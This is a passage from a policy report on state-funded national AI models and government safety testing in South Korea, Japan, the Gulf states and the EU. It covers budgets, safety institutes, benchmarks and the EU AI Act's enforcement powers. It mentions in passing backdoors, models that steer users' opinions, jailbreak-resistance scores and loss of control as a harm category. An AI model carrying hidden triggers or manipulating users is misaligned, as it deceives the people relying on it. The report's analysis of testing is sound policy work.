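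The ratio of spending on performance and infrastructure to spending on safety was 36 to 1 in 2024 and is growing quickly. Performance and infrastructure spending is due to rise by 116 percent in 2027 and safety spending by 36 percent, which implies a ratio of about 141 to 1 in 2026.

These sums only roughly compare spending on building models with spending on testing them. The larger sum includes 3.85 trillion won for GPU servers, which the government could also use for research and even safety tests. Without the servers, the ratio falls to about 84 to 1. The safety budget also covers work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, so only part of it goes to the people who test models. The institute's whole budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won. Based on the growth figures, this year's spending on performance and infrastructure is about 2.85 trillion won, or 320 times as much.

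Lee Ju-hee raised the figures at a parliamentary audit on 6 October, where she accused the ministry of pressing only the accelerator. 김 (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that the total was still 9.4 trillion won after the National Assembly's plenary session of 2 December. The amount for safety within it may have changed. By then, industry and academics were asking the government to become an early customer for Korean AI.

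### A frontier programme and a safety plan

The next model may be harder to test than any of the present ones. The government plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme in March 2027 to build a frontier model, while the existing competition continues. In July President Lee Jae-myung had told ministers to assume that South Korea would lose access to Mythos. He compared relying on it to having your front gate guarded by someone who might take offence, throw the gate open and leave. Bae replied that each team was getting 753 B200 chips and that South Korea could match Mythos with about 10,000, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*.

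Experts disagree with the government about whether it needs both projects. In Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model once it existed. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goal first, because next year's frontier will differ from today's. Bae says the two projects serve different needs and that the frontier model is partly a response to cyber threats.

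That purpose makes testing more urgent. Mythos worried governments because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and a Korean model of the same class would have the same ability. It would probably also come under the Basic Act's safety duties, since 10,000 B200 chips could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about five months. A smaller model may raise the same concern sooner, because the government also planned to train one of the existing national models intensively on security data before the end of 2026. A model that is better at finding weaknesses for defenders will usually be better at finding them for attackers too, and the security-trained model would probably fall far below the threshold.

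The ministry has promised a national plan for AI safety in December 2026. About 25 people from companies, public bodies and universities have been working on it since October, according to *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026). Kim Myung-joo has asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share. In his account, the institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do. The government could settle the question of access to a publicly funded frontier model without waiting for an amendment, by writing early testing into the terms before the programme starts in March.

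## Japan: domestic model funding and a coordinating safety institute

Japan's safety institute has had more money than South Korea's but has tested far less. It opened in February 2024, nine months before the Korean one, and has spent most of its time writing guides for companies. The Japanese government supports many model developers at once rather than running a knockout contest.

### Public money for Japanese models

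GENIAC, a programme that the economy ministry launched in 2024, helps pay for the computing that companies and research groups need to train general-purpose models. The National Institute of Informatics, a public body, has organised LLM-jp, which develops a family of models, since May 2023 and opened a research centre for it in April 2024. According to *LLM勉強会 安全性WGの取り組み* (鈴木, 2026), LLM-jp aims to build an open and transparent model that is strong in Japanese, and its model now beats OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of conversation in Japanese and English. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so LLM-jp's model is still sub-frontier.

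Japan plans to spend much more. On 19 December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promised to invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI measures and told the economy minister to work with companies on a domestic general-purpose model for robots and other machines. Her instructions appear in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan from the Cabinet Office (内閣府), which coordinates AI policy. A week after Takaichi's promise, the cabinet approved a draft budget that nearly quadrupled the economy ministry's funding for advanced chips and AI, according to Yang's *Japan quadruples chip and physical AI spending, deepens state backing for Rapidus*. These totals also cover chips, services and much else, so they don't show how much will go to models.

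The government's main reason for funding domestic models is that private money is scarce. Private investment in Japanese AI came to $0.93 billion in 2024, against $109 billion in the United States and $1.33 billion in South Korea, according to figures that a Cabinet Office official presented in March (齊藤 (2026), in *AISIへの期待*).

### A secretariat of about thirty

The Japan AI Safety Institute is part of IPA, a government agency for information technology. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency supervise it, and twelve ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies take part in its work, according to J-AISI (2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. In March 2026 the institute had about 30 staff, some of them part-time or shared with other organisations.

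In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules for handling information, which slows its responses. It also reports that it struggles to hire in a tight job market because civil service rules limit what it can pay.

In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office found that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or to evaluate models itself, and that it did not direct the public research bodies that know most about AI safety. The institute had offered other countries test data made by the National Institute of Informatics, and had published a testing tool that it paid NEC and other companies to build. It had not looked for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) or for models that steer their users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed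 small budgets and too few staff, and said that as a result the institute had only been able to produce guides.

The institute's useful guides include one that sets out ten things to check in an AI system and another on red-teaming. The institute has also compared Japan's guidelines for business with the American ones, which helps companies that have to follow both. It has led work on joint tests in the International Network, including tests in several languages. The Cabinet Office objects that none of this gives the government an independent view of what a particular model can do.

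### Growing to sixty, and then to a hundred

The government raised the institute's supplementary budget from ¥380 million in fiscal 2024 to ¥8.8 billion in fiscal 2025, 23 times as much. The fiscal 2025 economic package included more than ¥400 billion for AI, and the institute's supplementary budget was equivalent to about 2 percent of that. The institute's new funding is for tools that check answers in Japanese, guidelines on AI agents, research on robots that work beside people, and a study of how to test frontier models before release.

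経済産業省's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry's plan for part of the work, sets modest targets, including one guide and one tool for AI agents, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The ministry hopes these will lead companies to invest more in AI. That is a reasonable goal for an economy ministry, but officials could meet every target without finding out whether any model is dangerous.

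Takaichi wants the institute to reach 200 people, about the size of the British one. In its roadmap, the Cabinet Office plans for 60 during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, half of what she asked for. To get there quickly, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for a year or two. Five would write sector guidelines and work on data quality and certification, three would do administration, three would work on AI security and national security, one would handle relations with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI. The institute is hiring researchers and engineers separately, and it will need them more than the officials to test models. By July its secretariat had three teams, including one for evaluation and research.

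The roadmap includes tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists them in the same item as tests for deepfakes and copyright infringement, and the institute would start them only after building its testing environment. Weapons tests need far more specialised staff, so the institute will probably be able to check for deepfakes much sooner.

Access to unreleased models is also unsettled. The institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 that covers sharing methods, developing tools and exchanging views on where AI is going. The Cabinet Office wants to test new products from companies that sign such memoranda, but the terms it lists do not include early access. Takaichi's party wants developers around the world to commission the institute to test their models before release. In June, only six months after the original AI plan, the government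 published a draft revision that promised more cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) links the revision to fears of cyberattacks using models like Claude Mythos.

### The evaluation environment

The institute's main testing product is the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, free software released in September 2025. A company connects its chatbot or model, and the software sends it 258 questions. A second AI model grades each answer against the response the question's writers wanted. Someone at the company then completes a 92-item checklist on matters the software can't assess, such as whether the company keeps track of where its data came from. The result is a score on each of the institute's ten points, which include harmful output, false information, fairness, privacy, security and robustness.

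AIセーフティ・インスティテュート's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025年度版)* (2026) explains that there is no pass mark, because a medical chatbot and a shopping assistant need different levels of safety. The institute expects companies to use the software mainly to compare a system before and after a change. That is sensible, given the problems with using one AI to mark another. Researchers at the National Institute of Informatics found that automatic marking ranked 12 systems in roughly the same order as human judges did, but gave more top marks and often confused unsafe answers with safe ones. Such scores are therefore better evidence that a system has improved than that it is safe.

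The institute set up a task force to improve the software. Its members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft and Preferred Networks, some of which build models themselves. They complained that nobody had defined how much testing is enough to satisfy a customer or an auditor, and they wanted the state to supply test data in Japanese. The ministry's plans for more datasets should help with the test data. Defining how much testing is enough is harder, because the government would then be setting a standard, and Japan has so far preferred to advise.

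One of the ten points is that a system should not give out information about terrorism or crime. A test of this point measures whether the system refuses, so it has the same weakness as the Korean test of Kanana.

### JAI-Trust

JAI-Trust is a wider effort to build a shared Japanese benchmark, a standard set of test questions with an agreed way of marking them. About 60 people came to its first meeting in autumn 2025. The National Institute of Informatics paid for most of the first year, and the safety institute took over in fiscal 2026. By May 2026, 122 people from companies, universities and government were active in it, mostly as volunteers, according to *JAI-Trust*, a talk by the project's leader, Satoshi Sekine (関根聡, 2026).

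Nine of its ten groups each write tests for one kind of problem: bias, harmful conversations, false information, agriculture, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), leaks of private information, security and agents, images and other media, and robots. The tenth is building a platform to run the tests. It plans to keep the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them, whereas Inspect, the British institute's software, is entirely open. JAI-Trust acknowledges that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the method.

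None of the groups is responsible for weapons or for cyberattacks that use AI. For the security group, 大塚 (2026), in *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会*, defines security as protecting the AI system from attackers, such as people who corrupt its training data. This definition doesn't cover whether the system could help someone attack a hospital. The group's work on agents has so far consisted mostly of translating English test sets into Japanese and trying them on existing models. The group on conversations is starting with children, because an answer that suits an adult, such as one about Santa Claus, can be wrong for a child (杉山 (2026), in *「AI との対話によるリスク」分科会*).

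An earlier plan, from 2025, included a group for "misuse and jailbreaks", according to Sekine's earlier talk, *大規模言語モデルにおける安全性の実現*. By May 2026 the group's name had been shortened to "jailbreaks". It may still cover some misuse, but the economy ministry's list of test categories from January doesn't mention misuse either.

A third project will automatically and continually put awkward questions to models rather than relying on a fixed set. NICT, a public research institute for communications technology, announced it in October with Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet, and they hope to start running it in the next fiscal year (日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026)). This should make it harder for developers to prepare for the test, though the project again tests how models answer.

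### Who tested LLM-jp

The institute that builds LLM-jp has also done its safety testing. The safety group wrote 1,800 risky questions with careful answers, many on topics sensitive in Japan, and used this kind of material to train the model. Before the training, an early version answered a request for cruel ways to kill someone with a list of ten, but after the training it refused.

The group also compared 12 systems, including two versions of LLM-jp with 13 billion parameters, one with the safety data and one without. Three people rated each answer to 183 questions on a five-point scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first. LLM-jp came eighth with the safety data, ahead of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and last without it. This is good evidence that the data improved the model's answers, but both LLM-jp versions are old and small.

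No government body in Japan has published a dangerous-capability evaluation of LLM-jp or any other state-funded Japanese model. An unpublished evaluation is unlikely to exist, at least from before April 2026, when the Cabinet Office concluded that the safety institute could not evaluate models itself.

A tester independent of the developers would also be hard to find in Japan. Sekine leads both JAI-Trust and the safety work on LLM-jp, and is a deputy executive director of the safety institute. In his slides on JAI-Trust, he argues that it is difficult or dishonest for an organisation to evaluate its own model. JAI-Trust's answer is to have many organisations agree on the tests, which makes it harder for any one of them to choose easy questions. But someone with no stake in the model would still have to run the tests.

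### Testing as a condition of sale

Japan's 2025 AI law obliges companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and give advice, but it does not require developers to submit models for testing. The government has more influence as a customer. Its guideline on buying generative AI gives ministries check sheets to go through with suppliers, and the 2026 version calls for a new check after a major model update. Rechecking matters because a supplier can replace the model behind a service within months, and results for the old model may not apply to the new one.

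The state is also becoming a large customer. Its AI platform, Gennai, was due to reach more than 100,000 officials from about May 2026. Companies that want the contract have to answer questions about security and record-keeping, and JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* predicts that the platform will shape what suppliers in general offer in both areas.

But the guideline binds only companies that sell to the state, so a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, or sells only to private firms, can ignore it. A check sheet is also better at showing where a supplier stores its data than whether its model could help an attacker. Making a test a condition of GENIAC grants could reach developers that never sell to the government, though ministries would need someone to run the test.

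### Japan and South Korea

South Korea's safety institute had evaluated 42 models by April 2026, with six people doing the testing, while Japan's had no capacity to evaluate models itself. Funding doesn't explain the difference, since Japan's institute received ¥8.8 billion, eight or nine times the Korean institute's whole budget for 2026, though the money came late and part of it is for robot research.

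Japan's Cabinet Office groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source tools and researchers, and contrasts them with a "Japan model" in which companies and the state build benchmarks together and the government can run its own evaluations. On the evidence so far, South Korea is closer than Japan to having that government capacity. Korean officials could also require a test when they choose which teams stay in the competition, although safety has counted for little in those choices. Japan would have to write the requirement into many separate grants.

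Japan's approach may still suit some of what it plans to build. A robot running the prime minister's planned model could hurt someone by moving wrongly, and groups in JAI-Trust and among the companies that work with the institute are writing tests for that risk. Those tests would be little use for assessing the risk of cyberattacks from South Korea's planned frontier model. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 people, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The South Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images as well as text.

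## The Gulf states: well-funded national models and who tests them

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all paid for national models, but none of them belongs to the International Network. Japan has a safety institute, though it has tested little. As of early December 2026, neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia appears to have announced one. Most published safety tests of Gulf models come from the organisations that build them, with some from outside researchers.

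The Gulf governments were early backers of sovereign AI, and CNAS places them among the wealthy states that made up most of the 16 governments backing it in 2023. They disclose much more about their total investment than about the cost of any one model. Fast Company Middle East reports that Saudi AI companies have secured $9.1 billion in funding, but that figure does not show what the government paid for a model. The chips and data that developers used are a better guide to a model's cost.

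### The Emirati models

Falcon, the oldest Emirati model family, comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. The institute released a version with 180 billion parameters in September 2023 and much smaller ones over the next two years. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 built a second family, Jais, for Arabic and English, with the American chip company Cerebras and Abu Dhabi's state-backed Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The second generation of Jais has 70 billion parameters.

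MBZUAI also makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi models. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on worked examples of long reasoning, then rewarded it for correct answers to nearly 92,000 problems that a computer could check. The weights and code are public.

Three months later the university released a larger model that it had trained from scratch. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb used for South Korea's A.X K1 gives a training total of about 5 × 10^24 operations, more than twice A.X K1's total and half the EU's threshold for extra duties. The developers say it approaches the performance of Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model more than three times its size.

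The university published K2-V2's training data along with its weights, which the leading American companies do not do. A tester could search the data for material on dangerous pathogens, or check whether the model had already seen the test questions. The data includes about 107 billion words of academic papers from PubMed, arXiv and other collections, as well as a large amount of computer code. But anyone can also use what the university published to continue training the model for their own purposes.

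### ALLaM and Fanar

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, developed ALLaM. Humain, a company the Saudi sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, now works on the country's models as well as its data centres and cloud services. ALLaM has several versions, and Consensus Drift lists the project among those based on Meta's Llama. One version, a 7-billion-parameter preview, is small enough for outsiders to run on a single good graphics card.

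The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, develops Qatar's model, Fanar. The communications ministry sponsored the first version, which *Fanar* (2025) describes. That version centred on two small models. QCRI trained one, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch and built the other, with 9 billion, on Google's Gemma 2.

For the second version, in March 2026, QCRI replaced both with a single 27-billion-parameter model built on Gemma 3. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the whole effort ran on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. That is modest by the standards of the region's data centres. Each Korean team had three times as many chips, of a newer type, in the first half of 2026.

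Abbas and colleagues write that QCRI designed, built and runs every component with "no dependency on external AI providers". That is true of running the platform, since QCRI does not need Google's permission to answer a user's question, but the model itself was built from Google's Gemma. QCRI trained Gemma further on about 120 billion tokens, which took roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, less than a two-hundredth of what K2-V2 needed. Most of Fanar's knowledge of chemistry or programming probably comes from Google's training, so a rule that counted only QCRI's own computing would miss most of what went into the model.

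| Model | State | Developer | Parameters | Base model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | United Arab Emirates | MBZUAI | 70 billion | None | Weights and training data, December 2025 |
| K2-Think | United Arab Emirates | MBZUAI | 32 billion | Qwen 2.5 (China) | Weights and code, September 2025 |
| ALLaM | Saudi Arabia | SDAIA, then Humain | 7 billion (preview) | Llama (US) for some versions | Preview that outsiders have tested |
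| Fanar 2.0 | Qatar | QCRI | 27 billion | Gemma 3 (US) | Online platform, March 2026 |

### What the developers tested

MBZUAI was frank about K2-Think's weaknesses. Cheng and colleagues gave the model 100 prompts from each of 23 public safety benchmarks and scored how safely it responded, from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.83 on refusing harmful requests, 0.89 on staying safe through long conversations, and 0.72 on resisting jailbreaks. On a benchmark of requests for help with cyberattacks, it scored only 0.47. With 100 prompts, the true score could easily be 0.1 higher or lower, but even 0.57 would be poor. The developers acknowledged the problem and said they were improving the public version of the system. Those improvements would protect visitors to the university's website, but they would not stop someone who had already downloaded the weights from using the model to harm others.

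Like Kanana's scores in South Korea, the 0.47 doesn't show how much the model could help an attacker. In mathematics, the team did try to get the best possible performance from K2-Think. They tried more than 30 sets of instructions, had another model draft a plan for each problem, and used a further comparison to pick the best of three answers. K2-Think averaged 68 percent on four sets of competition problems, almost the same as OpenAI's o3, which had been a frontier model a few months earlier. The comparison slightly favours K2-Think, because the other models answered without this help. This was effectively capability elicitation, and the same methods would work for a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developers had the skills for at least the automated part of such a test, but for cyberattacks they measured refusals instead.

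K2-V2's report has a chapter on safety evaluation and red-teaming, which lists the safety issues the team identified. This puts MBZUAI ahead of many builders of national models, some of which have published no safety measures.

QCRI compared Fanar with eight other models, including ALLaM and Jais, on nine aspects of safety such as privacy, fairness, invented facts and resistance to jailbreaks. Fanar came second overall with 72.6 out of 100, behind Llama 3.3. Abbas and colleagues conclude that their extra training made the model safer than Gemma 3, which scored 70.5. Fanar resisted jailbreaks better than Gemma, by 60 to 48, but on "safety and alignment" it scored 86.5, down from Gemma's 92.8 and the lowest of the nine models. The training seems to have strengthened some safeguards and weakened others, which the overall score doesn't show. None of the nine aspects measures uplift.

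QCRI's most useful safety work is FanarGuard, a separate small model that checks prompts and answers for harm and for fit with local culture. The team trained it on 468,000 examples in Arabic and English, then compared it with seven other filters on five public English benchmarks and Arabic translations of them. FanarGuard's F1 score was 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic, where 1 means that a filter catches every unsafe item and raises no false alarms. WildGuard and MD-Judge beat it in English, with 0.86 and 0.85, but fell to 0.57 and 0.29 in Arabic. A safeguard that works in English can fail in Arabic, so a foreign institute that tests only in English could miss a serious weakness.

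FanarGuard uses a broader definition of harm than a weapons tester would. Abbas and colleagues give a song in the style of the Quran and a fake antivirus program that steals users' data as examples of unsafe requests. A recipe for Caribbean rum cake counts as safe but culturally unsuitable. These are reasonable choices for a public service in Qatar.

### Emirati rules and their borrowed force

The Emirates have many rules about evaluating AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. They counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 15 are Emirati. Their sample does not include Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

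The Emirati provisions come from three sources. A federal ministry published advisory ethics principles in 2022. The Central Bank told banks and other licensed firms in a 2026 guidance note to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, set up a scheme in 2026 under which its data protection commissioner accredits bodies that certify AI systems.

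Schwab and colleagues call this pattern "borrowed authority", because the evaluation duties with any force come from bodies that already had power over the firms concerned. The Central Bank's note is formally only guidance, but it works much like a law because a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. The drawback is that the Central Bank has no such power over a university like MBZUAI, which needs no banking licence to publish K2-V2 online.

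The reviews also look at different things from a dangerous-capability evaluation. The Central Bank checks whether a supplier is secure, as it would for any technology supplier. Schwab and colleagues regard the Dubai scheme as the most explicit arrangement for outside certification in their sample, but it checks compliance with the conditions for commercial use of AI that the zone's data protection rules set in 2023. Those rules contain the only two binding provisions the researchers found in the Emirates. The certifiers could in principle test what a model can do, but nothing in the mapping suggests they have to.

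Most countries forbid particular uses of AI, and the Emirati ethics principles also rule out certain abilities, such as hurting or deceiving people autonomously. Ten of the 24 prohibitions on abilities in the sample are Emirati. Officials could check a model's compliance with such a rule before release, whereas they can usually enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. But the Emirati rules mostly use "should", and nobody has the job of testing new models for compliance. The researchers also found no Emirati requirement to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI.

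The researchers identified 31 bodies that governments have created or proposed specifically for AI. Only four have enforcement powers, and two of these are Emirati: the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, and an AI and data authority that the government approved in June 2026. But the Emirates lack expert testers like those at the British institute, which can't order a company to do anything.

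The new authority's announced tasks do not include testing AI models, though it could acquire testers later. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it merges three existing offices, reports directly to the cabinet, and will set standards, write the national strategy and check that federal bodies comply. It will also do research and support cybersecurity, which are the announced tasks closest to testing.

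Some Emirati testing may be secret. Schwab and colleagues left out defence and national security, where governments often publish nothing. A security agency could be testing how useful models are for cyberattacks. An unpublished test might protect the Emirates, but it would not help people elsewhere who use the open-weight models.

### Saudi Arabia's risk score

Saudi Arabia's SDAIA published a single national framework for assessing AI risks in 2026. It covers all public and private organisations, and both general-purpose models and narrower systems. *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the framework to April and says it sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority adopted National Framework* dates it to 14 July and classifies it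 as a testing requirement. Gowling WLG's account is much more detailed, and says organisations must assess risks but may choose how.

The method has five stages, from describing the system to monitoring it in use. In the middle stage, an organisation rates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, each from 1 to 4, and multiplies the ratings. A score of 1 or 2 is low, 3 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high, and 16 catastrophic. A likelihood rating of 1 means the harm has less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a year.

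This arithmetic suits everyday risks better than dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 150 chance each year that someone will use its model to cause a disaster that threatens public safety. The likelihood scores 1 and the impact 4, which makes the risk medium. In the framework's worked example, a government office uses a language model to draft internal memos, and all eight risks are also rated medium. An organisation can still treat a medium risk seriously, but the score does not distinguish between the two cases.

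A developer would also need evidence to choose between 1 in 150 and 1 in 15, and the second figure would raise the risk to high. An uplift study could supply some of that evidence. The framework lists cyberattacks among the harmful uses to consider, but it includes no method for developers to find out whether their model would make one easier.

Saudi Arabia's National Cybersecurity Authority sets security rules and monitors compliance. Its *AI Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026) are meant to ensure that AI systems meet cybersecurity requirements. SDAIA's ethics principles come with controls and checklists, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. SDAIA also helped prepare the International AI Safety Report for a second consecutive year, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*, so its officials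 should know what dangerous-capability testing involves. But SDAIA developed ALLaM and leads the country's AI strategy, so it would not be an independent tester of that model.

### Small models and imported ones

The best defence of the Gulf states is that most of the danger lies in other models. K2-Think did nearly as well as o3 in mathematics, but it scored 71 percent on 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, against 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. On programming problems it scored 64 percent and GPT-5 scored 83. Those results date from September 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since. The Emirati and Qatari versions of Qwen and Gemma may also add little to the risk, because anyone wanting help with a weapon could have downloaded the originals.

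Meanwhile, Gulf governments are importing much more capable systems. In April 2026 the Emirati cabinet set a target of moving half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority*. In November, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI covering government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). An agent that mishandles residents' records could do a good deal of harm even if it cannot provide any information about pathogens.

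This defence is convincing for today's models, but it is a weak reason to have no testers. If the main risk comes from imports, the Gulf states still need someone to check how those systems behave in Arabic and inside their own ministries. The British institute did not design its tests of OpenAI's models for settings such as an Abu Dhabi school. QCRI's comparison of filters suggests that Arabic tests would be worth the effort. QCRI already has Arabic versions of five safety benchmarks and a team that can use them, so Qatar could start fairly cheaply.

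The governments have also publicly accepted the principle of testing. In November 2026 the Emirates joined a French declaration on protecting children from AI, at a forum where attendees heard that children must never be exposed to untested models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). A week later the Emirates and Qatar joined the United States and seven other countries in a declaration on guarding sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort against unauthorised transfer and misuse, which a state can support without testing any models.

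The gap would become serious if a Gulf state built a model close to the frontier. K2-V2 came from a university, and a government that can spend $3.54 billion on a cloud could pay for a training run many times larger. It could probably buy the chips faster than it could recruit and train biological weapons specialists to test the model. The Emirates set up a nuclear regulator before they had a reactor, so they have some experience of preparing oversight early. The AI and data authority would be the obvious place for a testing unit because it has enforcement powers. But it is also responsible for getting ministries to use AI agents, so its testers could end up delaying their own chairman's projects.

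## Europe: public language models and the EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can have a dangerous AI model taken off the market, which the British, South Korean and Japanese institutes cannot do. But its strictest rules apply only to very large models, and the models that European governments have paid for are mostly too small to be covered. The office therefore has more power over American companies' models than over Europe's national models.

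### Publicly funded models

European governments usually get a model by giving groups of universities and companies time on a public supercomputer. EuroLLM, for example, is the work of partners including the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, the University of Edinburgh and the translation company Unbabel. The EU supported them with a research grant and time on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona. They released a version with 9 billion parameters in December 2024 and later one with 22 billion. EuroLLM covers the EU's 24 official languages and 11 others.

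Spain used the same machine for ALIA, which the Spanish government presented in January 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the largest ALIA model, with 40 billion parameters, from scratch. The training data included much more Catalan, Basque and Galician text than commercial developers normally use.

OpenEuroLLM is a larger joint effort. Twenty universities, companies and supercomputing centres started it in February 2025 with €37.4 million, of which the EU contributed €20.6 million. They have until early 2028 to produce a family of open models for all official EU languages.

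Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. The research initiative behind it had about 20 million Swiss francs, plus time on a national supercomputer. Budgets like these understate what a model costs because projects usually get their computing time free.

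Mistral AI, a commercial developer in Paris, raised €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025, about 45 times OpenEuroLLM's total budget. Other governments also build on its models, which CNAS ranks as tied with Google's Gemma for the second most common base for national models, after Llama.

### Two levels of duty

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

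Article 55 sets extra requirements for developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk above the 10^25-operation threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Developers must test these models with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The harms can come from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control, which means an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop.

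Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closer than most laws to requiring dangerous-capability evaluations. Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions and found only two binding provisions that require developers to evaluate their models, Article 55 and one in South Korea's AI Basic Act. Article 55 lets developers do the testing themselves, without outside evaluators.

A code of practice from 2025 spells out the details, but it is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing mentioned in only two documents, this code and the British institute's description of its own methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

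Meta must still comply with the law, but it can choose another way to show that it does. The Commission could previously make a code binding on everyone. Schwab and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, removed that power, and there is not yet an official technical standard that could replace the code. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Meta's absence from the code matters especially for national models because so many of them use Llama.

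### From a request to a recall

Articles 89 to 93 describe what the EU can do when it suspects a problem with a model:

- Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor developers, and lets companies that build on a model complain about its developer.
- Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists send the office a formal alert. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, for two-year terms, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) explains.
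- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

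The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

When the British institute found weaknesses in GPT-5, OpenAI chose to fix them. If the Commission had similar evidence about a model on sale in Europe, it could order the company to act. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and the AI Office was the only one that could act on its findings.

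The Commission's powers over AI models work better after release than before. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Schwab and colleagues describe Articles 91 to 93 as supervision of models already on the market. Developers have to tell the Commission when a model passes the compute threshold, but they don't have to hand it over for testing. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

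A recall would also do little about an open-weight model. The Commission could make the developer remove the weights from its website, but it could not delete copies that others had already downloaded. Testing such a model would therefore be most useful before release, when the office's powers are weakest.

### Why the strictest duties miss public models

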